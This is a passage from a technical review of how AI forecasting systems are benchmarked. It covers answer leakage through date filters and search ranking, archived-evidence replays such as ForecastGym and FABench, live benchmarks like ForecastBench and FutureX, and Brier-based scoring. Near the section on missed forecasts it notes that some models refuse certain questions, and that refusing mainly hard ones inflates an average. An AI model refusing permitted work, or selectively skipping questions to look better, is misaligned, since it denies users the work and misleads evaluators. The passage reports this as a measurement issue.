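They also compared scores under the filter with scores on FutureX, a live benchmark. Across 11 runs the correlation was 0.92, which they take as evidence that the backtest closely mirrors real forecasting ability. That conclusion seems too strong, because the 11 runs came from only five systems and the live scores came from a single week. A leak that raised every system's score by the same amount also wouldn't change the correlation. The result supports using the filter to choose between systems during development, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

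### How removing pages changes the test

Removing a page that leaks the answer also removes what the page said before the leak. Paleka and colleagues point out that this can make a forecaster look better than it is. Suppose an article in May reports that a bill is almost certain to pass. The bill fails in June, and the newspaper adds a line to say so. In a backtest set in May, a filter that catches every leak removes the article because of the new line. A forecaster actually working in May would have read the original version and might have given the bill an 80% chance, for a Brier score of 0.64. The forecaster in the backtest never sees the misleading article, stays at 50% and gets a better score of 0.25.

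Filters can also block legitimate evidence, especially when they are given the answer. Two days before the 2026 Oscar nominations, the magazine *Variety* predicted that *Bugonia* would be nominated for Best Picture. Chai and colleagues' filter blocked the article as a leak because the prediction was correct, although any forecaster could have read it at the time. They accept such errors because an agent can usually find the same evidence elsewhere, whereas a single missed leak means the agent is no longer forecasting. *OracleProto* hides both the question and the answer from its filter, so the filter can't select evidence according to which answer it supports. But it still removes whole results, including any misleading evidence in them.

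Nobody has measured whether removing pages helps forecasters more than it hurts them. El Lahib and colleagues recommend storing dated copies of pages instead, so that an article from May would still read as it did in May.

### The claims of 2024

In 2024, four papers suggested that language models could forecast about as well as people, or better. That September, FutureSearch, a company that develops AI forecasters, published a critique of all four. The company declared a conflict of interest, because a simple system with superhuman accuracy would have made much of its work obsolete.

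FutureSearch had other objections besides leakage. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had found no significant difference between a group of models and a human crowd, but they used only 31 questions and counted Brier scores within 0.081 of each other as equivalent. The human crowd scored 0.19, so a forecaster who always answered 50%, which gives a score of 0.25, would also have counted as equivalent. Halawi and colleagues had written that their system came near the crowd, although it scored 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149. FutureSearch considered the Halawi paper by far the best of the four and objected mainly to how it presented the result.

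The other two papers had problems with leakage. Elvis Hsieh and colleagues compared market prices from 15 April 2024 with forecasts they had a model make later, using Google's date filter to hide what had happened since. Long Phan and colleagues claimed in a paper's title that language models were superhuman forecasters, based on a system that used two GPT-4o prompts and basic search. Critics found signs of leaked information, and Halawi reported that the result did not hold on other questions. The system had also beaten the human crowd only after its forecasts were statistically adjusted, and FutureSearch suggested that a fair comparison would adjust the human forecasts in the same way.

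FutureSearch made mistakes of its own and withdrew one criticism of the Phan paper after readers objected. It concluded that AI forecasters could already beat average and even experienced people, but were very unlikely to perform nearly as well as the crowd or the top 2% of forecasters on Metaculus.

### The AIA Forecaster

In November 2025, Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater made a more careful claim about their system, the AIA Forecaster. Ten agents search and forecast independently, and a supervising agent runs more searches to settle their disagreements. A formula then moves the final probability away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious. In a backtest on 498 questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the median superforecaster. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so Alur and colleagues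 call the two indistinguishable.

Without the formula, the system scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues answered the objection from 2024 by applying the same kind of adjustment to the human forecasts. Their system stayed ahead even at the adjustment strength that helped the superforecasters most.

Leakage is harder to rule out. The system's advantage is about 3% of the superforecasters' score, so leaked answers to about 3% of the questions, if those were of average difficulty, would be enough to explain all of it. Alur and colleagues had a model review 4,411 search responses, and it flagged 236. From a manual check of 502 responses, they estimated that 1.65% of all responses contained information from after the forecast date.

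That estimate may be too low. Flagged responses made up 16% of the manual check but only 5% of the full set, which makes the reviewing model look better at catching leaks than it was. Nine of the 421 checked responses that the model had passed contained leaks. If that rate held for all the passed responses, about 89 would contain leaks, instead of the 26 in the published estimate. The overall leak rate would then be about 3%, though nine cases are too few to give a precise figure.

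Two further checks suggest that the leaks did little harm. When Alur and colleagues removed everything the model had flagged, the score of a simpler version of the system rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. When they instead set the forecast to 50% on every question with at least five flags, it rose to 0.1166. Both changes are much smaller than the gap between the system and the superforecasters. But neither check accounts for leaks the model missed.

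Only a live test avoids this uncertainty. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the system on open prediction markets and hid the market prices from it. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.1002 (lower is better), while the market price scored 0.1111. Without search, it scored 0.3609, worse than answering 50% every time. The improvement from search can't have come from leaks, so evaluators who ban search to prevent leakage would be testing a much weaker forecaster.

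The live test covered only 64 markets, so chance could explain the system's lead over the market price. In a larger backtest on market questions, the system did worse than the price, scoring 0.1258 against 0.1106. The live test shows that the system can forecast well without leaks, but it included no superforecasters, so the claim that the system matches them still depends on the backtest.

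## Replaying the past from recorded evidence

Evaluators can save web pages while a question is still open and, once the outcome is known, have agents research the question using only those pages. This removes the need to filter today's web. The saved pages don't change, so agents can still find misleading articles even if their publishers later corrected them.

Besides the text of these pages, a forecaster working at the time had a search engine that picked a few pages out of millions, using its ranking at that date. The forecaster also received the news day by day. Benchmarks differ in how much of this they preserve, and later information can still leak in through the parts they don't reproduce.

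### Stored pages with present-day ranking

FutureSearch saves a separate collection of web pages for each question in its benchmark, Bench to the Future. While a question is open, research agents search the live web and typically find 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses, according to FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduced the second edition, BTF-2, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025.

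Agents search the collection through RetroSearch. As FutureSearch explains, RetroSearch sends the agent's query to Google's live search. It then drops every result that isn't in the collection, has a small language model write new snippets from the stored text, and returns the remaining results in Google's usual format. The agent reads old text but sees the pages in the order Google ranks them today. Wang and colleagues object that this ranking can still leak hints about later events, a risk FutureSearch acknowledges. The same query can also return different results in a later run.

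*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) found that the benchmark's first edition gave results comparable to forecasts made on open questions with the live internet. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) found that agents did about as well on general research tasks with RetroSearch as on the live web. But similar scores don't rule out a leak through ranking, because hints from the ranking could make up for pages missing from the collection.

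With a stored collection, evaluators can also test research and judgment separately. Liptay and colleagues first had four models do their own research on the BTF-2 questions. They then gave the same models fixed summaries that an earlier project had gathered from the live web, and allowed no further searching. The table shows the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Model | Own research | Fixed summaries |
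|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best forecaster when it did its own research, but it fell behind Gemini when both read the same summaries. Its lead therefore seems to come from finding better evidence. Hints leaked through Google's ranking could also explain the lead, since only the agents doing their own research used RetroSearch. But such hints should have helped all four models, and the other three scored about the same whether they did their own research or read the summaries.

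Research and judgment both failed on a question about whether Brazil's lower house would approve a long-stalled bill on the circular economy by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 ran 17 searches on bill numbers and procedure and gave approval a 30% chance. It never searched for COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host, which gave the government a strong reason to pass the bill. In a second run, the model found the summit but still gave only 35%. The house approved the bill on 29 October. A stronger system that FutureSearch had built had put the chance at 70%, citing the summit.

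A stored collection doesn't prevent a model from using what it remembers from training. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, trained on data up to January 2026, seemed to use knowledge of later events when it answered the October questions. Each edition therefore stops being a fair test once models are trained on later data, and FutureSearch has to keep collecting new material. The third edition, BTF-3, has 2,386 questions with forecast dates in late April and May 2026.

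Claude Opus 5 has the best score of any single model on BTF-3, but its training data runs to May 2026. FutureSearch asked it about five hard-to-guess events from that month, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby, and it got all five wrong. Its lead over other models was also no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff, where remembered outcomes should have helped most. These checks make it unlikely that the model knew many outcomes. FutureSearch concedes that fresher background knowledge may have helped it search. Zhang and Stadie showed that evaluators can't separate this advantage from leakage using scores alone.

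### Archives with their own search

Evaluators can remove present-day ranking by running their own search engine over an archive. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. It replayed resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and set each question's cutoff to the day before its market closed. Whenever the agent searches or opens a thread, the database checks each item's creation time against the cutoff, so the agent can't get around the restriction by rewording a query.

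Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, with Qwen3-32B gaining the most, from 0.234 to 0.179. But the choice of questions exaggerates this benefit. Ye and colleagues started with 3,427 resolved markets and had a language model check whether Reddit posts from before the close strongly supported the side that won. From the markets that passed, they selected 216 to balance the outcomes and topics. If Reddit users confidently expected a candidate to win, for example, the market could enter the benchmark if she won but would probably be excluded if she lost. As Wang and colleagues point out, the set therefore favors questions that the archive already answers, so an agent can do well by simply believing Reddit.

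Later information can also affect which posts are in the archive. Ye and colleagues dropped posts with a voting score below five or fewer than three comments, but votes and comments can come after the cutoff. A post written hours before the cutoff may be in the archive only because the event made it popular the next day. This probably matters little for older posts.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) also preserves the order in which news arrived. Its agent starts on 24 December 2025 with 7.1 million news articles and 330 questions, and decides when to move on to the next day. Each new day adds that day's articles and the answers to any questions that have resolved. The agent can run commands on a computer, so the evaluators block its access to the web and to the folders that hold later articles. Like *FutureSim*, *WorldReasoner* (2026) fixes the evidence and lets evaluators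 choose the simulated date, but it also collects explanations after the outcome, which its software must keep from the agent.

FutureSim's questions require a short answer instead of yes or no. At the end of the simulation, GPT-5.5's highest-probability answer was correct on 24.8% of them. Accuracy fell to 17.9% when Goel and colleagues stopped adding news after the first day. When they instead asked each question separately, one day before it resolved, accuracy rose to 31.2%. The agent in the main run could have read the same articles, so it lost about six percentage points by failing to find them or to revise its forecasts. Replacing the agent's own research with a single search for the question's title halved accuracy.

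FutureSim's archive holds reliably dated copies, so the main risk of leakage is in the questions. A language model wrote them from Al Jazeera articles that reported the outcomes. Goel and colleagues filtered out easy questions, but the events chosen still reflect what made the news.

### An archive combined with the live web

An archive can't leak later text, but it may lack the relevant page. FABench therefore draws half of each list of search results from an archive and half from the live web. The archive holds 20.1 million news pages saved before the forecast date of 1 July 2026 and 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood on that date. Its search ranks documents by matching words, using only statistics from before the forecast date.

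For the other half, the system searches Google with a date filter, downloads each page, and uses a language model to judge whether the text was public before 1 July. The model isn't given the question or the answer. It removes clutter such as lists of recommended articles, then withholds the page from the agent if the remaining text contains later information or its timing is unclear. In the runs that used only web search, it withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages.

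Leakage can still happen in three ways. First, Google's current ranking still determines which web pages are chosen, as in RetroSearch. Second, the reviewer can make mistakes. Wang and colleagues had the same model review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, and it found later information in only 14 of the pages it had passed. This test wouldn't catch a page that the model misjudged both times. Third, the Wikipedia articles cover subjects named in the questions and their sources, and Wang and colleagues disclose that some questions were written with the outcomes visible. The choice of articles could therefore hint at the outcomes even though their text is old.

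To see how much the web might leak, Wang and colleagues ran every model with the archive alone and with the screened web alone. On the Brier Index, where higher is better, all eight models did slightly better with the web, by 0.9 points on average. They conclude that missed leaks can explain at most this small lead. That holds only if leak-free web pages would be at least as useful as the archive, which seems likely but is unproven. In any case, the archive alone gave about four fifths of the benefit of using both, so most of the improvement from search doesn't depend on the reviewer.

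The comparison also showed that the archive lacked useful evidence on technology, health and culture. For questions on these topics, the archive alone raised scores by roughly 2 to 3.5 points, while the archive and the web together raised them by 4 to 6. Many of these questions are about whether an announced product, drug approval or film will arrive on time, and the best evidence is often on a company's or regulator's own site.

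Models that read more pages gained more from research, but their scores without search did not predict the gain. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but it read less than one full page per question and gained 2.4 points. Kimi K3 read about seven and gained 5.8 points. The comparison covers only eight models, so it doesn't prove that making Claude read more would help.

### Recording the search results themselves

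The remaining step is to record what a search engine returned while the question was open. Prophet Arena, a live forecasting benchmark, uses such recordings to audit a search tool that is supposed to hide later pages. Tao and colleagues report that its developers acknowledge errors in their leak detection and leaks through ranking. The published files omit the page text, so other researchers can't replay exactly what an agent would have read.

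Tao and colleagues built ForecastGym to make that replay possible. They describe the difference from a date filter formally. Let $\mathcal{W}_t$ be everything on the web up to time $t$, and let $S(Q,\mathcal{W})$ be the results of queries $Q$ on the web $\mathcal{W}$. An evaluator who searches at a later time $T$ and filters by date gets

$$E_t^{\text{date}} = \{d \in S(Q,\mathcal{W}_T) : \text{date}(d) \le t\}.$$

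ForecastGym runs the queries at time $t$ itself. For search service $k$, it stores

$$E_t^{(k)} = S_k(Q_t,\mathcal{W}_t) \subseteq \mathcal{W}_t.$$

The date filter admits old pages with new text and drops undated pages, even if they existed at the time. Everything in the second formula was public at time $t$, whatever date the page carries, and the service chose and ranked the results before anyone knew the outcome. Dates were a poor guide in practice. Only 36.8% of the stored documents had one, and 6.7% of those had a date later than when ForecastGym retrieved them.

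The first batch opened on 14 September 2026. Tao and colleagues screened 6,754 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi that would close within two weeks. They excluded questions priced below 10% or above 90% as near-certain and chose 150, of which 109 were about sports and culture. Every two days, they queried four commercial search services: Serper (which returns Google's results), Tavily, Exa and Parallel.

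A language model wrote up to four search queries for each question at each collection time. The queries covered what would settle the question, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and why the likely outcome might not occur. If a service's results left a gap, the model could send that service two more queries. The batch contains 131,000 results in 614 evidence states, each holding the results for one question at one collection time. The search requests cost about $130.

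After the outcomes are known, a model reads the recorded evidence states in order and gives a probability at each one. The recording can't contain later text, but the model might still remember the outcome. Tao and colleagues therefore ranked only models released before the batch opened. They also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the ranked questions had resolved. When given no evidence, it scored 0.266, worse than answering 50% every time, so it showed no sign of knowing the outcomes.

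### Searching again after the outcome

To compare recording with date filtering, Tao and colleagues took 60 settled questions and reran two queries for each, using the services' own date filters. A language model that knew the outcomes then checked the results for information from after the cutoff date. The table shows the share of results that contained such information, the share of questions whose results nearly stated the outcome, and the Brier score of Gemini 3.8 Flash when it forecast from those results.

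| Search results | Later information | Outcome all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded at the time | 3% | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, rerun with filter | 17% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, rerun with filter | 18% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, rerun with filter | 27% | 92% | 0.080 |

The recorded results score above zero partly because the checking model sometimes raised false alarms, for instance over an article about an earlier game. In other cases the deciding fact was already public, such as a film's review score that had passed the threshold. The rates for the reruns are therefore somewhat too high, but false alarms can't explain the difference.

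Exa's filter removed every result dated after the cutoff but kept all undated results, which were 61% of the total. Exa's results effectively revealed 92% of the outcomes with the filter and 90% without it. Serper's filter still let through some results dated after the cutoff. Parallel isn't in the table because its filter can only exclude older pages.

The leaks made Gemini look like a much better forecaster than it was. With the same queries, it scored 0.224 using recorded evidence and 0.080 using Exa's filtered results. The market price just before the events scored 0.176 on the full batch.

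### Separating the search service from the model

All models in the main comparison read the same search results from Tavily, so differences in their scores can't come from better searching. The best model released before the batch opened, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 0.217, well behind the market. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were within 0.003 of it, and chance could explain those differences. Only Claude Sonnet 5 was clearly worse, at 0.244. It was too confident that events it considered unlikely wouldn't happen, and events it gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time.

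Tao and colleagues then kept the model fixed and changed the search service. Gemini scored 0.212 with Parallel, 0.213 with Exa, 0.218 with Tavily and 0.255 with Serper. The gap of 0.043 between the lowest and highest scores is larger than the gap of 0.027 between the best and worst models, and Tao and colleagues conclude that the choice of search service can matter more than the choice of model.

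That comparison depends heavily on one service and one model. Without Serper, the range between services shrinks to 0.006, and without Claude Sonnet 5, the range between models shrinks to 0.003. The models also could not open pages and read only the text each service returned. Tavily and Parallel return longer content or selected excerpts for AI agents, while Serper passes on Google's results. An agent that can open pages might lose much less by using Serper.

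Even so, a benchmark's scores can't be attributed to the models if each agent uses its own search service. Four out of five web addresses in ForecastGym came from only one of the four services. When all four models switched from Tavily to Exa, their ranking changed, and Claude Sonnet 5 improved enough to come close to the others.

### Missing information and misreading

To find out why the models trailed the market, Tao and colleagues examined 111 evidence states, from 49 questions, where the models' Brier scores were more than 0.1 worse than the market's. This time they gave Gemini the outcomes and had it look for the fact that would have improved each forecast. By its assessment, public information missing from the evidence accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading the evidence did. Most often, another search service had returned the missing fact or nobody had searched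 for it.

One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Every model had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, but three of them misread this evidence and gave probabilities from 43% to 60%, while the market gave 6%. For a question about an album's first-week sales, by contrast, all four search services returned forecasts of at most 46,000. The market put the probability of more than 50,000 at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. Traders had apparently followed sales or streaming data that the search services didn't cover.

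Gemini first checked the evidence the model had seen, so a fact available in several places counted as misread. This order favours the finding. On the other hand, traders are likely to have had extra information in the states where the market did much better. Gemini was also judging with hindsight, which makes a decisive fact look easier to recognise than it was. The result explains the largest gaps to the market better than it explains forecasting errors in general.

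FABench gives some indirect support. Its agents chose their own search queries, and on 54 questions with a matching market, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 Brier Index points below the market and 2.7 above it. Without search, all eight scored below the market. But the sample is small, and half of the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket had attracted less than about $10,400 in trading, so their prices may have been easier to match.

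ForecastGym also tested how models carry information from one collection to the next. In the main setup, Gemini saw its previous forecast and kept short notes. When it had neither, its forecasts moved almost twice as much between collections, and only half of those moves matched the direction of the market's. Rereading all earlier evidence worked about as well as notes but used twice as much input text. Notes can also preserve a mistake. Before Norway's central bank raised rates in September, all four models kept writing about softer inflation and lowered their probability of a rise while the market's went up.

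### The price of replay

ForecastGym can't test how well an agent searches, because the forecasting model has to use queries written by another model. An agent that noticed the missing sales data couldn't search for it. Testing a new search strategy requires collecting a new batch while its questions are open. Bench to the Future and FABench let the agent write its own queries, but it can find only pages that the archive or the screened search covers.

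Missing pages are also hard to diagnose. Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult BTF-2 questions. On 89 of the questions, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the collection lacked a crucial page, the model reasoned badly, or an unlikely event happened.

Replay makes comparisons more precise because every system can answer the same questions from the same evidence. On BTF-3, FutureSearch's own system scored 0.116 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120, with 95% intervals that largely overlap (0.109 to 0.123 and 0.113 to 0.128). Most of that uncertainty comes from the difficulty of the questions, which is the same for both systems. When FutureSearch compared them question by question, the difference was highly significant.

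This still takes many questions. In FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), a comparison on 1,810 questions had a margin of error of about 0.003, and halving that margin would take four times as many questions. ForecastGym has 144 scored questions. Removing Gemini's memory in ForecastGym worsened its last forecasts by 0.013 on average, with an interval from 0.003 better to 0.032 worse. ForecastGym's question set can expose a leaking date filter, but it is too small to rank models of similar ability.

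Fast feedback lets a developer try many changes on the same questions, and some of the changes they keep will have helped only by chance. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their strongest system's results on BTF-2, and FutureSearch uses live tournaments as its final test.

Goel and colleagues see an advantage in agents being unable to influence replayed events, because evaluators can use real events without simulating how the world would respond. But this also means evaluators can't learn from a replay whether publishing a forecast or acting on it would have changed anything. ForecastGym's trading test, for example, fills every order at about the recorded price and limits the stake to a dollar at each collection. A real agent with a million dollars would move the price, and other traders might treat its purchase as new information.

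## How live benchmarks are built

A live test needs no date filters or archives, because the answers don't exist yet. Evaluators must still decide, for example, where to find enough questions that will resolve soon and what to do when a model misses a deadline. These decisions affect what the scores mean.

Three large benchmarks are built very differently. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with human forecasters. *FutureX* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and three universities, presents a benchmark for agents that search the web. Prophet Arena, introduced by Yang, Mahns and colleagues in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), uses events from the prediction market Kalshi.

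| | ForecastBench | FutureX | Prophet Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 250 from markets and forecasting sites, 250 from data series | About 500 a week, mostly from website templates | 20 new Kalshi events a day |
| Rounds | Every two weeks | Daily in 2025, weekly by March 2026 | Several forecast times per event |
| Time to resolution | 7 days to 10 years for data series | Up to a week | Varies by event |
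| Evidence | Each team's own, plus a market price | The agent's own searches | The same for every model, including market prices |
| Forecast | Probability | Answer | Probability |

### Where the questions come from

Prediction markets are the easiest source of questions, because people have already written the questions and the rules for settling them, and the market price serves as a baseline. Prophet Arena uses only prediction markets. Its organisers choose events for their popularity, variety and pattern of recurrence. One event can contain many yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team in the NBA championship. The 1,367 events in the paper contained 72,136 markets, so Yang and colleagues average the Brier scores within each event before averaging across events. This keeps a few events with long lists of candidates from dominating the result.

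A benchmark that takes its events from a prediction market also inherits the market's mix of topics. Sports made up 76% of Prophet Arena's events and politics only 7%. Yang and colleagues report that the main patterns held when they weighted the categories more equally.

ForecastBench currently has 500 questions per round, half of them from markets, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Software writes the other half by filling in fixed templates from five sources: the economic databases FRED and DBnomics, Yahoo Finance, Wikipedia, and ACLED, which records political violence and protest. One of these questions asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the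 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30-day period over the preceding year. The prompt includes the current value of the series and an explanation of what it measures.

Templates produce questions with little effort, but some sources supply far more questions than others. When Karger and colleagues described the original design, ACLED accounted for 3,220 of the 4,375 data-series questions in their bank. They drew equally from every source so that conflict data would not dominate a round. Each round at that time had 1,000 questions, half of them about pairs of events. For each pair, forecasters had to give a probability for every combination of outcomes, such as a stock index reaching a record high while the economy avoids a recession. Current rounds include only questions about single events.

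FutureX gets most of its questions from websites that regularly publish new figures or rankings. Its developers started with 2,008 sites and kept 195. A language model drafts a question template for each site, and a person checks it. Software then varies details such as the date or the rank. For example, one question might be which car will rank first on a Chinese website's list of popular SUVs, and another might be which will rank third on its list of minivan sales.

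FutureX uses few prediction-market questions. In one week of July 2025, its software collected 487, and language models filtered out 294 as harmful or subjective. The developers then cut the remaining 193 to 36 by removing most yes-or-no questions, which they considered too easy because a random guess is right half the time. Lucky guesses are a problem only because FutureX scores answers instead of probabilities.

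Question templates need a source that publishes regularly, which excludes most one-off events. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes an alternative in which AI agents research the web to write and resolve questions. The agents wrote 1,499 questions and resolved them several months later.

### Who gathers the evidence

FutureX tests an agent's search and judgment together. Each agent chooses its own searches and has at most 30 minutes per question. All agents start on the same schedule, because an agent that ran a day later could read an extra day of news.

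Prophet Arena separates searching from forecasting. A single search agent, GPT-4o with web access in the published tests, collects headlines, excerpts and links for each event. Every model receives the same material, as in ForecastGym, and also sees the latest market prices. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) notes the drawback that agents can't do their own research in such a test. If GPT-4o misses an important article, every model has to forecast without it.

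Whether a benchmark lets models do their own research can change which model looks best. In BTF-2, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 led only when it did its own research. That research would improve Claude's score on FutureX but not on Prophet Arena.

ForecastBench has separate leaderboards for different conditions. On the Baseline leaderboard, models have no tools and see no market prices. On the Tournament leaderboard, teams may use any method, including search and combinations of models, and the question file gives them the market price from ten days before the deadline. A model can score well on these questions by repeating that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's code and data, reports that the institute plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard. Metaculus' *FutureEval* keeps conditions constant by running major models with one fixed prompt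 on most of the platform's open questions.

### Deadlines and missed forecasts

ForecastBench's organisers draw each set of questions ten days before the forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people when a round includes them. AI teams have only 24 hours to upload their forecasts, from when the questions appear at midnight UTC until the next midnight, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. Karger and colleagues say the short window makes it harder to game the test or answer the questions by hand. The organisers publish the forecasts a day later.

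In Prophet Arena, models forecast the same event several times as it approaches. Yang and colleagues found that several leading models were more accurate than the market long before an event, but less accurate as it drew near. Models can thus look better or worse against the market depending on when a benchmark collects their forecasts. Some sports markets also stay open during the game, so traders can react to the score while a model is still using old search results. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude forecasts from the last three hours.

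A model that misses a live deadline can't make the forecast afterwards. FutureX averages the forecasts each model did make, so models are scored on slightly different questions. To test the effect of missing forecasts, its developers repeatedly sampled 500 forecasts and deleted between 1% and 20% of them at random, which made the scores only slightly noisier. But real forecasts may not be missing at random, because some models refuse certain questions. If a model refuses mainly hard questions, its average improves, and deleting forecasts at random would not reveal this. OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini without search refused so often that the developers left them out of the results.

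ForecastBench fills in missing forecasts instead. Its original design used the crowd's forecast from the due date for market questions and 50% for questions about data series. Karger and colleagues conceded that the rule for market questions might seem too generous, but they chose it so that teams would not gain an advantage over others by copying prices from the market websites.

By August 2026 the rule was stricter. Dominus reports that an entry needed forecasts for 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and that the software filled in 50% for any missing forecast. If the market probability of an event is 2%, a blank will almost certainly receive a penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.0004 for a forecast of 2%. Leaving 5% of such questions blank would worsen the average score by about 0.0125, which is large compared with the differences between leading systems.

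### Who decides the answer

For prediction market questions, benchmarks normally accept the platform's ruling, even if traders disagree about whether an event met the wording of the question. This saves work, but a forecaster can predict the event correctly and still get a bad score because it interpreted the rules differently from the platform.

FutureX removes subjective questions to avoid disputes. On the day a question resolves, the software visits the source website four times, and a language model extracts the answer. The developers report obtaining answers for more than 97% of the questions, but some of those answers could be wrong, for example if the model read the row for the wrong date in a table.

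ForecastBench resolves questions about data series using the latest available data, so a revision like the one to UK growth can change a forecast's existing score. FABench avoids this by using the first published figure.

Karger and colleagues also devised a provisional score for market questions that are still open, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the crowd's forecast from the previous day. This gives an early indication of accuracy because crowd forecasts tend to move toward the outcome. But a forecaster that has noticed something the crowd has missed scores badly until the crowd notices it too.

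*Foresight Arena* (2026) addresses the worry that organisers might alter forecasts or results. Agents submit their predictions to programs on Polygon, a public blockchain. The blockchain also stores commitments, which in such systems are coded records that fix a prediction before others can read it. Anyone can enter an agent without approval, and anyone can recompute its full score history. The benchmark reports a Brier score and an Alpha Score, which measures how much better a forecast was than the market consensus. It does not score trading profit, because profit also depends on how much an agent bets and when. The first live evaluation covered five language-model agents over 50 rounds.

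A public record of this kind prevents organisers from quietly dropping an agent's bad forecasts. But it cannot settle what an ambiguous question meant, and it does not show whether an agent worked out its probability or copied it from the market.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Entries join ForecastBench at different times, so they answer different questions. Comparing their average Brier scores would be unfair because some questions are nearly settled when the round begins. Half of the market questions, by Dominus's count, have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. An entry that happened to get many of these would have a low Brier score without much skill.

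The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. If $b_{ij}$ is forecaster $i$'s Brier score on question $j$, and $\gamma_j$ is the difficulty of that question, the adjusted score over $n_i$ questions is

$$d_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j (b_{ij}-\gamma_j).$$

On the Tournament leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A forecaster that matched this price would get an adjusted score of zero, and one that did better would get a negative score.

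Data series have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the forecasts, using a model called two-way fixed effects:

$$b_{ij} = \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the forecaster's usual level of error, $\gamma_j$ is the difficulty of the question, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever these two don't explain. If forecasters who usually do well all do badly on a question, the model treats the question as hard. It can compare two forecasters who answered different questions, as long as other forecasters link them through shared questions. For example, GPT-4.5 has no questions in common with the superforecasters, so Bastani and colleagues compare them through other language models that share questions with each, though errors can build up along such a chain.

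The institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true abilities it knew. Dominus reports that the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

The adjustment assumes that a forecaster's advantage or disadvantage against the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus tested this assumption on 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that it was false. When the market's Brier score on a question was 0.1 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. A typical model's adjusted score therefore improves on a harder set of questions even if the model is no more skilled. The effect on the superforecasters' score was only about 0.0006 because they happened to get a balanced mix of easy and hard questions.

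### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the institute adopted the Brier Index, $100\,(1-\sqrt{BS})$, as its main score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, use the superforecasters' overall Brier score at the time, 0.086, as an example. Its square root is 0.293, which gives an index of 70.7. (They report 70.6, presumably because they started from an unrounded score.) Someone who gave the correct answer a probability of 70.7% on every question would get the same index. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. A forecaster who always gives the correct answer 51% favors the right outcome every time but has an index of only 51.

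An adjusted score can be negative, so the leaderboard software has to make it positive before taking its square root. For example, the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. On those questions, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. The software adds the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, which was then 0.0769, and gets 0.0596. The square root is 0.244, which gives an index of 75.6.

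Everyone's index shifts as more questions resolve, because the average difficulty changes. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported an index of 80.3 for the superforecasters on market questions. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the figure was correct at the time. Four months later the index was 75.6, although their forecasts were the same and their adjusted score had hardly changed. Dominus traced the fall to a 37% rise in average difficulty. Readers can compare indexes published on the same day, but a change over several months may have nothing to do with the forecaster.

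Kučinskas and colleagues originally wrote that the index is strictly proper, like the Brier score. A reader objected that on a single question it equals 100 minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome in percentage points. This linear score rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error. The error makes little practical difference because the software takes the square root only after averaging over many questions, so the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the averaged score.

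The overall score gives equal weight to the market half and the data-series half. The superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved data-series forecasts, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each data-series forecast. A few surprising outcomes on market questions can therefore change the overall score considerably.

### The wait before a score counts

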